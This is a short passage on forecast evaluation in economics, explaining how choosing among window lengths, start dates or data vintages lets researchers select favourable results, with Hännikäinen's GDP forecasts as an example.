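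Researchers can also select results before anyone decides what to publish, by trying several window lengths, as in Rossi and Inoue's simulations, or several start dates or versions of the data. In Hännikäinen's GDP forecasts, the 40-quarter window's disadvantage against the expanding window ranged from 0.3 to 12 percent, depending only on how the analyst treated data revisions. Hännikäinen reported all four combinations, but a paper that reported only one could have presented the windows as nearly equal or the expanding window as clearly better.
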